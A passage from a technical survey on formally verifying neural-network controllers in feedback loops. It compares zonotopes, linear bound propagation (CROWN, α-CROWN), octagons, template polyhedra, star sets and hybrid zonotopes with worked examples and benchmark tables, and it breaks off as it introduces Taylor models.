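Discarding the generators was harmless only because a set with one coordinate has no tilt. It loses precision in the two-coordinate version of the loop, where the plant also rotates the state by 45 degrees. If the verifier re-boxes the set each round, the half-width grows by a factor of 0.75 × √2, about 1.06, each time and reaches 1.8 after ten rounds, whereas it falls to 0.15 if the verifier keeps the zonotope.

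The growing list of generators slows the analysis. Every unstable neuron adds one, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) notes, and disturbances add more. The two-coordinate loop starts with two generators and has 42 after ten rounds. A controller with 200 unstable neurons would add 10,000 over the fifty rounds of the quadcopter problem. According to Lemesle and colleagues, the number of steps in an operation is at least the number of generators times the number of dimensions, so each round takes longer than the one before.

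Order reduction limits the number of generators. The program ranks the generators by size, keeps the largest, and replaces the rest with a box around their sum, which needs only one generator per coordinate. The new set contains the old one, so the analysis stays sound. But boxing tilted generators brings back the wrapping effect for that part of the set. In the rotating loop, reducing to two generators per round is the same as re-boxing, with the same growth to 1.8. Reduction also loses dependencies between quantities, because the replacement generators use new symbols that no other quantity shares.

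How much this matters depends on the cap. If the cap is high, only small error terms go into the box, and in a contracting loop they shrink before they have been wrapped many times. Trapiello and colleagues allow 200 generators in all their experiments. The rotating example is a favorable case because its generators each point in one of four directions, and a program can add parallel generators without loss. A rotation by 37 degrees would introduce new directions in every round.

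### From linear systems to image classifiers

This algebra was developed for other uses before it was applied to neural networks. João Comba and Jorge Stolfi introduced affine arithmetic in 1993 for computer graphics, representing each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols. In 2005 Antoine Girard used zonotopes to compute reachable sets of linear systems with disturbances. The main operation there is a linear map, which can be computed exactly on zonotopes. To limit the number of generators, he replaced some of them with a bounding box, choosing those for which this lost the least precision.

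In 2018, AI², by Timon Gehr, Matthew Mirman and colleagues, brought zonotopes to neural networks. It treated a ReLU as a branch in a program, cutting the zonotope at zero, following both parts and joining them again. Later that year, DeepZ, by a group including Gehr and Mirman, replaced the cutting and joining with the strip described above. Both tools were designed to prove that small changes to an image don't alter its classification, which involves one pass through the network and no feedback. Much of the later engineering has had the same goal, so its benchmarks test large networks more than long horizons.

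### Two lines per neuron

A zonotope's strip has parallel edges because one generator has to serve both. Linear bound propagation drops this restriction and gives each unstable neuron separate upper and lower lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph and is the tightest straight upper bound over the whole range. The lower line passes through the kink, and its slope can be chosen. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) developed this method, called CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. DeepPoly, published in 2019 by the group behind DeepZ, works in much the same way.

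To bound an output from above, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of neurons one layer earlier, and the verifier repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain. Coefficients that reach the same input by different paths add up with their signs, so they can cancel. The verifier takes the worst case over the input box only after combining these coefficients. The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first bound every neuron in the earlier layers by the same procedure.

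In the running example, the next state is x − 0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x). For an upper bound, the first neuron gets its lower line, αx, and the second its upper line, 0.5(1 − x). The sum is

next x ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25,

which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. A slope of 0 gives a bound of 1.0, which is enough to show that the state doesn't grow. A slope of 0.5, parallel to the upper line, gives the zonotope's 0.75. With a slope of 1 the bound is 0.5, the true value. The lower bounds mirror these.

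### Choosing the lower slope

CROWN sets the slope of each lower line to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines, on image classifiers with up to seven layers of 1,024 neurons, using 100 test images per network. CROWN certified image changes 19 to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin did, but took roughly twice as long.

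On the running example, the rule sets the slope to 1 and gives the exact answer, but a small change to the input can make the bound looser than necessary. If the starting interval is [−1.1, 1] instead of [−1, 1], the first neuron's range extends further below zero than above, so the rule switches the slope to 0 and the upper bound rises from 0.5 to 1.0. A slope of 1 would still have given 0.5. The rule uses only the neuron's own range, but the best slope depends on what the rest of the computation does with that neuron.

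Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treat the slopes as parameters and improve them by gradient steps, much as one trains a network. In the example the bound is 1 − 0.5α, so every step increases α until it reaches 1. Any value between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the program can stop at any step, and a poor optimisation run only makes the bound less precise. This version is called α-CROWN. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes it as tuning the bounds of the hidden layers and the output together.

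Joint tuning makes α-CROWN competitive with linear programming, the solver-based alternative. If the ranges l and u of all neurons are fixed, the best slopes can match the solver's bound but not beat it. Changing the slopes in early layers also tightens l and u in later ones, whereas the solver keeps these ranges fixed, so α-CROWN sometimes gets a better bound. Xu and colleagues report a speed-up of around 30 times over a basic solver-based method within branch and bound, a search that splits unresolved cases. The gradient steps repeat the bound computation many times, which weakens the claim that linear links need no optimiser. But they use the same matrix products as the rest of the method and run on the same hardware.

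The table compares the half-widths for the running example and for its rotating version with two coordinates.

| Method | Running example, 1 round | Running example, 10 rounds | Rotating version, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 1.5 | 57.7 | 1,845 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0, re-boxed every round | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Zonotopes, re-boxed every round | 0.75 | 0.056 | 1.8 |
| Zonotopes, generators kept | 0.75 | 0.056 | 0.15 |
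| Linear bounds, slope 1, re-boxed every round | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.031 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |

Linear bounds with well-chosen slopes are tighter even in the rotating version, where re-boxing enlarges them by a factor of √2 every round, because the controller halves the state and more than offsets that growth. A weaker controller reverses the order. With a gain of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the re-boxed linear bounds grow by 27 per cent per round, while the zonotope with its generators kept shrinks by about 4 per cent per round in the long run. Keeping the shape is therefore more useful for slow controllers and long horizons, while choosing better lines within the round helps more when the controller contracts the state strongly.

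### Computation and memory

Pushing a zonotope with p generators through a layer takes about as long as running the layer on p + 1 inputs. In a network of k layers with M neurons each, the later layers may carry up to kM generators, and each layer multiplies every generator by a matrix with M² entries. The total time grows as k²M³, the same order as for CROWN, which bounds each layer's neurons by substituting back through all the earlier layers. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while an exact solver of the time could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons.

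A zonotope stores a column for every unstable neuron so far. Back-substitution needs to store only the coefficients for the layer it has reached and the two lines for each neuron, but it must keep the whole network available for the next pass. These passes may not all be necessary. Singh and colleagues, whose storage format appeared in the previous section, also built a new analysis, SkipPoly, that matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 of their test networks and was at least as fast on half of them.

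A fair objection to domains richer than boxes is that they make poor use of graphics processors (GPUs). The strongest reply so far is Scepter, a system that Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues presented in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (November 2026). Much of the work in these analyses is finding which coefficients can be nonzero. This depends on the network's architecture and not on its weights. Each output of a convolution, for example, depends on a fixed window of inputs. Existing programs repeat this work on the ordinary processor in every analysis, while the GPU is idle. Scepter does it once per architecture and generates a purely arithmetic program that works for any weights and any input region. The bounds are provably the same as before in exact arithmetic, but the proof does not cover rounding errors.

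The experiments covered eight analyses and 44 networks, mostly image classifiers. They ran on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. The table gives the geometric mean speed-ups for the networks that both systems completed. ERAN is the original implementation of DeepZ and DeepPoly.

| Compared with | Hardware | DeepPoly | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | GPU | 5.7 | not tested |
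| GPUPoly | GPU | 6.6 | not tested |
| IVAN | GPU | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Neuton | GPU | 30.7 | 13.1 |
| ERAN | CPU | 87.4 | 522 |

The largest factors come from comparisons with the oldest or most general competitors. Against auto_LiRPA, the library underneath α-CROWN, the advantage is 8.5 times on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons but only about 2 times on those with 100,000 to a million. Controllers normally have fewer than 10,000 neurons, so the higher figure applies to them. DeepPoly's peak memory was lower than auto_LiRPA's by a factor of 1.4 and lower than Neuton's by a factor of 3.1. DeepPoly ran on a network with 13.6 million neurons, while the best competitor reached only 968,000. DeepZ reached only 558,000, which fits the expectation that generators take more memory than back-substituted coefficients.

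One test used 80 stability claims about a neural quadrotor controller. Each claim was that an energy-like quantity falls from one step to the next throughout a region. Both programs split the region and bounded each piece with DeepPoly. Scepter proved all 80 claims within 19 seconds each, while auto_LiRPA proved 12 within its limit of 25 seconds. Scepter processed a median of 6.3 million pieces per second. On a second set, with nine control systems, Scepter settled 33 of 36 cases and auto_LiRPA settled 32. Splitting and linear bounds evidently work well together, so a user need not choose between them. But these claims cover only one step, so the test doesn't show how tight the bounds stay when each step starts from the enclosure computed in the previous one.

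### What gets through to the plant

A verifier can compute excellent linear bounds for the network and lose nearly all their value at the next step. In the running example, the zonotope for the action is

u = −0.5ε₁ − 0.125ε₂ + 0.125ε₃,

whose range is [−0.75, 0.75]. That is wider than the exact range of [−0.5, 0.5] that boxes gave. If the network tool passes only this range to the program that moves the plant, the next state lies in [−1.75, 1.75], and the zonotope has done worse than the box at greater expense. Tightening the range with better slopes or by splitting can bring the result down to 1.5 at most. The valuable part was the term −0.5ε₁, which tells the plant program that the action opposes the state, and a range has no place for it.

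The handover that Trapiello and colleagues blame for lost links occurs even in verifiers that use DeepPoly or star sets for the network. Another design used CROWN and kept the link between state and action within each round, but dropped it between rounds. Li and colleagues give a similar recipe for α,β-CROWN, the successor of α-CROWN. The user writes the controller and the plant as one computation, so back-substitution runs through both and the action can cancel against the state. The tool returns a box, and the next round starts from that box.

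Trapiello and colleagues keep the noise symbols through both the network and the plant. In their symbolic zonotopes, each generator has a label that identifies its noise symbol. The network's output is a formula in the state's symbols plus new ones for the activation errors, and the plant's equations operate on that formula. When the program adds two quantities, it adds columns with matching labels, so ε₁ in the action cancels against ε₁ in the state.

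Their small example has the plant next x = sin x − u + 0.1w, with x between 0 and 1 and a disturbance w between −1 and 1. The sine becomes 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄, where s₁ is the state's symbol and s₄ covers the curvature. The network contributes u = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂. Subtracting gives

next x = 0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅,

an interval of width 0.9. If the plant program received only the ranges of sin x and u, the width would be 1.64, because the two coefficients of s₁ would add up instead of cancelling.

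Labels also help when the plant model takes several small steps while the controller holds its action. Suppose x(1) = −x(0) + u and x(2) = −x(1) + u, with x(0) and u both between −1 and 1. The action cancels, so x(2) equals x(0). Symbolic zonotopes return [−1, 1], while plain set arithmetic treats the second u as a new unknown and returns [−3, 3]. An engineer can therefore shorten the plant's time step to make the model more accurate without losing dependencies.

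With this method, Trapiello and colleagues took 1.5 seconds on a laptop to analyse 20,000 plant steps of a cart stabilised by a rotating weight. The controller had three layers of 100 neurons but acted only once every 1,000 steps. A car model with a 500-neuron controller took 21 seconds for 10,000 steps. Both models were discrete-time approximations of competition problems, so the proofs don't cover the original continuous motion, and the times are not directly comparable with those of tools that cover it.

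Multiplication can lose linear dependencies. Near a nonzero centre, a product is almost linear. For example, (1 + 0.1ε₁)(1 + 0.1ε₂) becomes 1 + 0.1ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ + 0.01ε₃, which keeps the links to both factors. The product of ε₁ and ε₂ alone has no linear part, so the transformer returns a fresh symbol linked to neither factor. Sines over wide angles and ReLUs over wide ranges cause the same problem. Symbolic zonotopes failed on one of the twelve test problems, a double pendulum whose four state variables could each start anywhere in an interval of width 0.3. The error symbols grew until the enclosure could neither confirm nor refute the claim. Splitting the starting set into 20 pieces, using the labels to choose which direction to cut, settled the claim in 5.1 seconds. Polynomial zonotopes address the same error by storing the curvature.

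## Describe the set by linear inequalities: octagons, template polyhedra and star sets

Cutting a zonotope with a plane usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope. If a verifier splits a ReLU at its kink, or a test in the program rules out half of the states, the verifier has to enclose the remaining piece in a larger zonotope or ignore the cut. Linear inequalities avoid this problem because a cut adds one more inequality to the list. They also change how bounds are computed. A zonotope transformer uses one approximation chosen in advance. With inequalities, the verifier records everything the analysis has established and finds the tightest bound that follows from it by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

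### General polyhedra

A polyhedron is the set of points x with Ax ≤ b, where each row of the system gives one inequality. Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced polyhedra as an abstract domain in 1978. Polyhedra can express any linear relation among any number of variables, and they include boxes and zonotopes as special cases.

A bounded polyhedron is also determined by its corners, and some operations are easier on the corners than on the inequalities. A program can intersect two polyhedra by combining their inequalities, and can find the smallest polyhedron containing both by combining their corners. It needs the second operation when the two branches of a ReLU rejoin, for example. An analysis that uses both operations has to convert between the list of inequalities and the list of corners, and one list can be exponentially longer than the other. A box around the values of 50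 neurons has 100 inequalities and about 10¹⁵ corners.

If the program works with inequalities alone, their number can explode instead. When a layer computes one action from 50 neurons, the program has to eliminate the 50 old variables to get bounds on the action. It eliminates a variable by combining every inequality that bounds it from above with every one that bounds it from below. Ten of each give 100 new inequalities. If half of these bound the next variable from above and half from below, eliminating it gives 2,500, and another even split gives about 1.6 million. Many of them are redundant, but finding out which takes further computation. According to Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, the memory that polyhedra need in practice grows exponentially with the number of variables.

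### Octagons

Octagons restrict the inequalities to the form ±x ± y ≤ c, with at most two variables and coefficients of 1 or −1. In two dimensions, an octagon has at most eight sides. The earlier *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices* allowed only differences, x − y ≤ c, and bounds on single variables. An octagon over n variables has up to 2n² inequalities, so the memory it needs grows with n². For the six states and two control inputs of the quadcopter from the first section, an octagon would need 128 numbers, compared with 16 for a box.

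The central algorithm, called strong closure, makes implied inequalities explicit. For example, x − y ≤ 2 and y − z ≤ 3 together imply x − z ≤ 5. Miné builds a graph with two nodes for each variable, one for x and one for −x, and turns each inequality into an edge whose length is the bound. The length of the shortest path between two nodes then gives the tightest implied bound. An extra rule combines bounds on single variables, so that x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2 give x + y ≤ 3. The algorithm takes time proportional to n³. Afterwards the program can read off the range of any variable, and it can test whether one octagon lies inside another by comparing their lists of bounds.

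Miné designed octagons for ordinary programs. His example program simulates a random walk of m steps, each +1 or −1, and records the final position in an array indexed from −m to m. Fixed intervals cannot prove that the position stays within the array, because the value of m is unknown when the analysis runs. An octagon can, because it relates the position to m.

Octagons are poorly suited to network layers. Miné's assignment rule is exact if the program adds a constant to a variable or sets one variable to another plus a constant. For a general formula, he suggests applying interval arithmetic to the variables' ranges, which discards the links between the new value and the old ones. Nearly every weight in a trained network requires this general method. In the running example, the weight of −0.5 breaks the link between state and action, so the next state gets the same range as with boxes,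 [−1.5, 1.5]. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, in *The Octatope Abstract Domain for Verification of Neural Networks*, argue that any domain without an efficient affine map performs poorly on layered networks, which largely explains why octagons are rare in this field.

The octagon's shape is precise enough for the running example. The smallest octagon around all the pairs (x, u) includes the inequality |x + u| ≤ 0.5, and since x + u is the next state, the answer would be exact. Octagons also exactly represent the square that rotates by 45 degrees per step. If it rotates by 22.5 degrees, the smallest octagon grows by about 8 per cent per step after the first, and by a factor of 4.3 over a full turn, compared with a factor of 72 for the box. To get this precision, the verifier needs another way to compute the bounds.

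### Template polyhedra

Sriram Sankaranarayanan, Henny Sipma and Zohar Manna introduced template polyhedra in 2005. The user chooses a list of directions δ₁, …, δₘ in advance, and the verifier stores one number per direction, the largest value of δᵢ · x over the set. To move the set through a linear step x ↦ Ax + b, it solves one linear program for each direction:

maximise δᵢ · (Ax + b) over all x in the current polyhedron.

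The list of inequalities never grows, whereas the list for a general polyhedron can grow very quickly. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) points out that boxes and octagons are templates with particular directions. An octagon over the quadcopter's eight variables would require solving 128 linear programs per step.

The choice of template directions can determine whether verification succeeds. Suppose the controller is u = −0.5x and the action has twice its usual effect on the plant, so the next state is x + 2u. Every state then reaches 0 in one round. The table compares three templates over the pair (x, u), for x between −1 and 1.

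| Template | Inequalities | Largest next state |
|---|---|---|
| Box | \|x\| ≤ 1, \|u\| ≤ 0.5 | 2 |
| Octagon | The same, with \|x + u\| ≤ 0.5 and \|x − u\| ≤ 1.5 | 1 |
| Box with one more pair of directions | \|x\| ≤ 1, \|u\| ≤ 0.5, x + 2u = 0 | 0 |

The octagon contains the point x = 0, u = 0.5, although the controller never outputs 0.5 at x = 0. As a result, neither the box nor the octagon can prove that the next state stays within 0.5 of zero. Bounding the set in the direction (1, 2), which comes from the plant's equation, proves it immediately.

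In a linear loop, the equation also determines which directions the verifier needs at earlier steps. To bound δ · x exactly after a step with matrix A, it needs a bound in the direction Aᵀδ before that step, and one in the direction (Aᵀ)²δ a step earlier. For a rotation by 45 degrees, these directions repeat, so eight are enough for any horizon. A rotation by 37 degrees requires four new directions at every step, or about two hundred over fifty steps.

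One remedy is to let the template change over time. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, choose new directions at every step for linear plants with network controllers. They use the singular value decomposition of the network's linear layers, which gives the directions each layer stretches most and least, and they account for the shape of the activation functions. They then compute the bound in each direction by branch and bound. This resembles Lohner's turning frames for differential equations, but the polytope can have more faces than a box.

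Bacci and Parker chose their directions from the controller instead. Their policies pick an action at random, with probabilities a network computes from the state. The verifier uses mixed-integer programs to bound the network's outputs, and splits each set until the probabilities vary little within a piece. It then computes an upper bound on the probability of failure. In one task, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. For the larger of two starting regions, using octagons, the verifier proved in 33 minutes that the ball never stops. With boxes, it took 30 minutes and could only show that the probability of failure is at most 0.63.

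In a second task, a car must not overtake the vehicle in front within seven steps. Bacci and Parker sampled the policy and aligned the template with the boundaries between its actions. They also tested a shortcut that merges a new set into an earlier one that contains it. The table shows the bounds on the failure probability for the stricter of their two splitting thresholds.

| Template | With merging | Minutes | Without merging | Minutes |
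|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.084 | 85 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.078 | 60 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Directions from the policy | 0.47 | 70 | 0.038 | 113 |

The custom directions followed the policy well enough to need the fewest pieces when nothing was merged, but octagons gave the best bound in both columns. Bacci and Parker suspect that the custom template grouped together large regions that eventually overlapped with the unsafe region. On a third task, balancing a pendulum with three possible actions, only boxes finished within the three-hour limit.

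### Star sets

A star set attaches linear inequalities to the coefficients of a generator representation. It has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and a polyhedron of permitted coefficients:

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Cα ≤ d.

If the inequalities only keep each coefficient between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. Parasara Duggirala and Mahesh Viswanathan used stars to verify linear systems in 2016, and Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues applied them to neural networks in 2019.

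An affine map changes the centre and the basis vectors, as it does for a zonotope, and leaves the inequalities alone. A cut h · x ≤ g becomes one new inequality on the coefficients,

(hᵀV)α ≤ g − h · c,

where V is the matrix of basis vectors. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, prove that both operations are exact. Neither requires the verifier to eliminate a variable, so stars avoid the explosion of general polyhedra. The old coefficients remain in the description, and the solver deals with them when the verifier needs a bound. Finding the range of one coordinate takes two linear programs, and testing whether a star is empty takes one.

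### Splitting a ReLU or relaxing it

For an unstable neuron with input xⱼ, the exact method cuts the star at xⱼ = 0. The ReLU leaves the positive part unchanged. On the negative part, the verifier sets the j-th entry of the centre and of every basis vector to zero. The union of the two resulting stars is exactly the set of possible outputs.

The running example starts with x = α, for α between −1 and 1. The first neuron splits this star at zero. In each half, the second neuron's input has only one sign, so it causes no further split. The next state is 0.5α in both halves, which gives [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5]. Neither piece will straddle zero in later rounds, so two stars are enough for any number of rounds.

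The alternative is the triangle relaxation, which keeps a single star. If the neuron's input ranges from l to u, the verifier represents its output by a new coefficient β and adds three inequalities:

β ≥ 0, β ≥ xⱼ, β ≤ u(xⱼ − l)/(u − l).

They describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over this range. Linear bound propagation uses the same upper line but must choose one lower line for each bound it computes. The triangle includes both lower edges, and the solver finds the best combination.

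In the running example, let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), so the next state is x − 0.5p + 0.5q. To find the upper bound, the solver makes p as small and q as large as the triangles allow. For x ≥ 0, this means p = x and q = 0.5(1 − x), so the next state is 0.25x + 0.25, which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 0.5. For negative x, the next state is at most 0.25. By symmetry, the lower bound is −0.5, so a single star gives the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5].

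This result depends on the controller's gain. The triangles are loosest at x = 0, where they allow a next state of 0.25 though the true one is 0. With u = −kx for a gain k between 0 and 1, the upper bound is the larger of 1 − k and k/2, which is exact for k up to 2/3. A gain of 1 takes every state to 0 in one round. Splitting the star gives that result, but the triangles give [−0.5, 0.5], the same as a zonotope.

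The next table gives half-widths for these methods, and includes the rotating version of the loop with two coordinates.

| Method | Running example, 1 round | Running example, 10 rounds | Rotating version, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagons with interval arithmetic for general assignments | 1.5 | 57.7 | 1,845 |
| Smallest octagon around each round's image | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| One star, triangle relaxation | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.0044 |
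| Split stars | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |

On the rotating version, zonotopes that kept all their generators reached 0.15, and re-boxed linear bounds with the best slope reached 0.031. The single star improves on both because it keeps its tilted shape from round to round and uses the tighter relaxation within each round. The exact method needs eight stars on this version.

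### How many stars and how many linear programs

Every split can double the number of stars, so N unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ of them. The actual number is usually far smaller, because most combinations of signs are impossible in a space of few dimensions. Fifty neurons that read five inputs can divide the input space into at most about 2.4 million regions, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of signs. If the rotating loop turns by 37 degrees instead of 45, it evaluates forty neurons in ten rounds, which could produce up to about a trillion stars. The exact method produces forty.

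With triangles, the verifier keeps a single star, but each unstable neuron adds a variable and three inequalities to it. The verifier also solves two linear programs per neuron to find the bounds l and u. A quadcopter controller with 200 unstable neurons would require at least 20,000 linear programs over fifty rounds, and those in the last round would each have about 10,000 variables and 30,000 inequalities. Zonotopes grow at the same rate, but their bounds can be computed without a linear programming solver.

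The standard test for these methods is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Antal and colleagues ran both methods on four safety claims, with eight threads for the exact method and one for the triangle method. These are the average times.

| Claim | Exact splitting | Triangle relaxation |
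|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 hours | 38 minutes |
| 2 | 12.4 hours | 39 minutes |
| 3 | 279 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 4 | 98 seconds | 11 seconds |

The exact method settled every case except three on the second claim, which reached the 48-hour limit. The relaxation proved only some of the cases. For the fourth claim, Antal and colleagues list 13 networks individually. The exact method proved 12 of them safe, and the relaxation proved 7. In one of these networks, the relaxed analysis found 76 unstable neurons, enough to produce more than 10²² stars. The exact analysis produced 13,143 stars and proved the claim in about three minutes, while the relaxation took 17 seconds and failed to prove it.

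The difference was larger for networks that keep a drone at a fixed height. The relaxation finished each of the 16 cases in under 90 seconds but proved none. The exact method proved nine claims, disproved three and ran out of time on four. One of its proofs took 45 minutes, on a network that the relaxation analysed in less than a second.

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so the failures come from treating each neuron separately and from errors that build up through the layers. Relaxations that cover several neurons at once can be tighter. The ACAS Xu and drone tests were both open-loop. Approximation errors compound in a closed loop, so Bak and colleagues consider exact ranges an important building block for verifying controllers.

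NNV, a tool by Tran and colleagues, implements both methods and can also analyse closed loops. Stanley Bak's tool nnenum concentrates on ReLU networks and avoids some linear programs by carrying a zonotope along with each star. If the zonotope shows that a neuron's input has only one sign, nnenum skips the linear program for that neuron. This never changes the result, because the zonotope contains the star.

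### Octatopes and hexatopes

A more precise prefilter should leave fewer linear programs to solve. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues therefore proposed two shapes between zonotopes and stars in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (2024). An octatope is a star whose coefficients satisfy octagon inequalities, ±αᵢ ± αⱼ ≤ b. A hexatope allows only difference inequalities, αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b. These inequalities restrict the coefficients, not the neurons, so the network can have arbitrary weights. This removes the main obstacle to using octagons in networks.

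Finding a bound is also simpler. For a hexatope, it is equivalent to a minimum-cost flow problem on a network with one node per coefficient and one edge per inequality. For an octatope, the network is about twice as large, because the translation replaces each coefficient with a positive and a negative copy. Bak and colleagues cite a textbook estimate that one of the specialised algorithms for flow problems is 200 to 300 times faster than the usual method for linear programs.

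When the exact method splits a star at a neuron, the new inequality rarely has the form an octatope permits, so the verifier has to find the smallest octatope that contains the piece. This step, called contraction, takes up to one linear program per possible inequality, and the number of possible inequalities grows with the square of the number of coefficients. The table gives the number of linear programs for one ACAS Xu network and claim.

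| Prefilter | To bound neurons | For contraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope, ignoring cuts | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope with contraction | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

Octatopes reduce the number of programs used to bound neurons to near the minimum of 1,886, which no prefilter could avoid because those neurons do change sign. But contraction takes far more programs than this saves. In all seven cases that Bak and colleagues tested, the zonotope that ignored cuts used the fewest programs in total, and the octatope used more than the method without a prefilter.

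Existing flow solvers did not speed up the analysis, though faster ones could still change the comparison. On one network with 38,748 bounds to compute, the commercial solver Gurobi took 0.17 milliseconds per bound, treating each problem as an ordinary linear program. A flow algorithm from a Python library took 1.9 milliseconds per bound, and numerical problems made it fail in 0.65 per cent of calls. Over the whole analysis, Gurobi took about 7 seconds and the flow algorithm about 74. Bak and colleagues report no overall speed-up and say that both contraction and the flow solvers need to improve first.

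### Other activations

The exact method works for any activation made of finitely many straight pieces. Antal and colleagues cut the star into one part per piece and apply each piece's linear formula to its part. For the relaxed version, they take the endpoints of all the pieces within the neuron's range and compute the smallest convex polygon around them. This adds one variable and at most two inequalities per piece, and they prove that no convex relaxation of the single neuron is tighter.

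This covers the hard tanh, which follows its input between two limits and stays constant outside them, like an actuator that saturates. It also covers the unit step, which jumps from one value to another and suits controllers that switch something on or off. The smooth tanh and sigmoid have no straight pieces, so using them means accepting an approximation.

Antal and colleagues tested the unit step on a thermostat controller with two hidden layers of ten neurons. One claim was that the heater switches off when it is running and the temperature is between 22 and 23 degrees. The exact method disproved this in 32 milliseconds and produced an input for which the heater stays on. The relaxation could not decide the claim. The other claim was that the heater switches on at any temperature up to 17 degrees, with no lower limit. Both methods proved it, the relaxation in 111 milliseconds and the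 exact method in 77.

### Branches as binary variables

An exact analysis does not have to store its stars in a list. A hybrid zonotope represents all the branches in one set, by adding generators whose coefficients can only be −1 or 1:

c + G₁ξ + G₂ζ, with every ξᵢ in [−1, 1], every ζᵢ equal to −1 or 1, and A₁ξ + A₂ζ = b.

Each choice of ζ selects one convex piece, which may be empty. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), each unstable ReLU adds one binary coefficient, four continuous ones and three equations. The description therefore grows linearly with the number of unstable neurons, while a list of stars can grow exponentially. However, checking whether the set intersects the forbidden set requires solving a mixed-integer program, which may have to search exponentially many branches.

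The user can limit this search by capping the number of binary coefficients. If a binary coefficient may instead take any value between −1 and 1, the exact ReLU becomes the triangle. Zhang and Xu rank the unstable neurons from all layers and rounds by the area of their triangles, −lu/2, and keep binary coefficients only for those with the largest areas, up to the cap. Raising the cap never enlarges the enclosure, and the result is exact once the cap covers every unstable neuron. In the running example with a gain of 1, the enclosure is [−0.5, 0.5] with no binary coefficients, [0, 0.5] with one for the first neuron, and the true value of 0 with two.

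Zhang and Xu tested the method on two carts with springs and dampers. The controller and the model of the carts were recurrent networks, which carry memory from one time step to the next. The number of unstable neurons rose from three at the second time step to nine at the fifth, so nine binary coefficients gave the exact reachable sets. Using only two gave larger sets that were still sound. The method can also work backwards from a forbidden set to find all the starting states that lead into it, which gives an engineer a complete set of faults instead of a single example. However, the test was very small, and the guarantees apply to the network that imitates the carts, not to the carts' original equations.

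The quadcopter's original equations contain products and sines, which have curved graphs that no finite number of flat pieces can represent exactly. A verifier that uses stars has to enclose them between linear bounds in every round, which introduces error even if it treats the network exactly.

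## Carry curved dependencies: Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes store the curvature of sines and products as a polynomial, instead of enclosing it between linear bounds. They are most useful in closed loops, where the plant and controller are both nonlinear functions of the same state. Their curved parts can then cancel, as their linear parts do, but only if the verifier keeps both.

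### A parabola in a zonotope

Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let y = x². A zonotope stores x as ε₁. Over this range the square has no linear part, so the transformer returns y = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, where ε₂ is a new symbol. If a later step computes y − x², the analysis squares x again and gets 0.5 + 0.5ε₃, with another new symbol. The difference is 0.5ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which ranges from −1 to 1, although the true value is always 0. Star sets help only partly because they are convex, and any convex set that contains the parabola also contains the point (0, 1), where y − x² equals 1. If the analysis instead stores x as α and y as α², the subtraction gives exactly 0.

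Feedback performs subtractions of this kind. Suppose the plant is next x = 0.5x + x² + u and the trained controller is u = −x². The controller cancels the square, so the loop halves the state at every step. A zonotope gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state, the same as a box, because it uses different symbols for the two squares. With polynomials, the squares cancel, leaving 0.5α.

### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

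A Taylor model of a function f is a polynomial p together with an interval I, called the remainder, such that

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in a given box.

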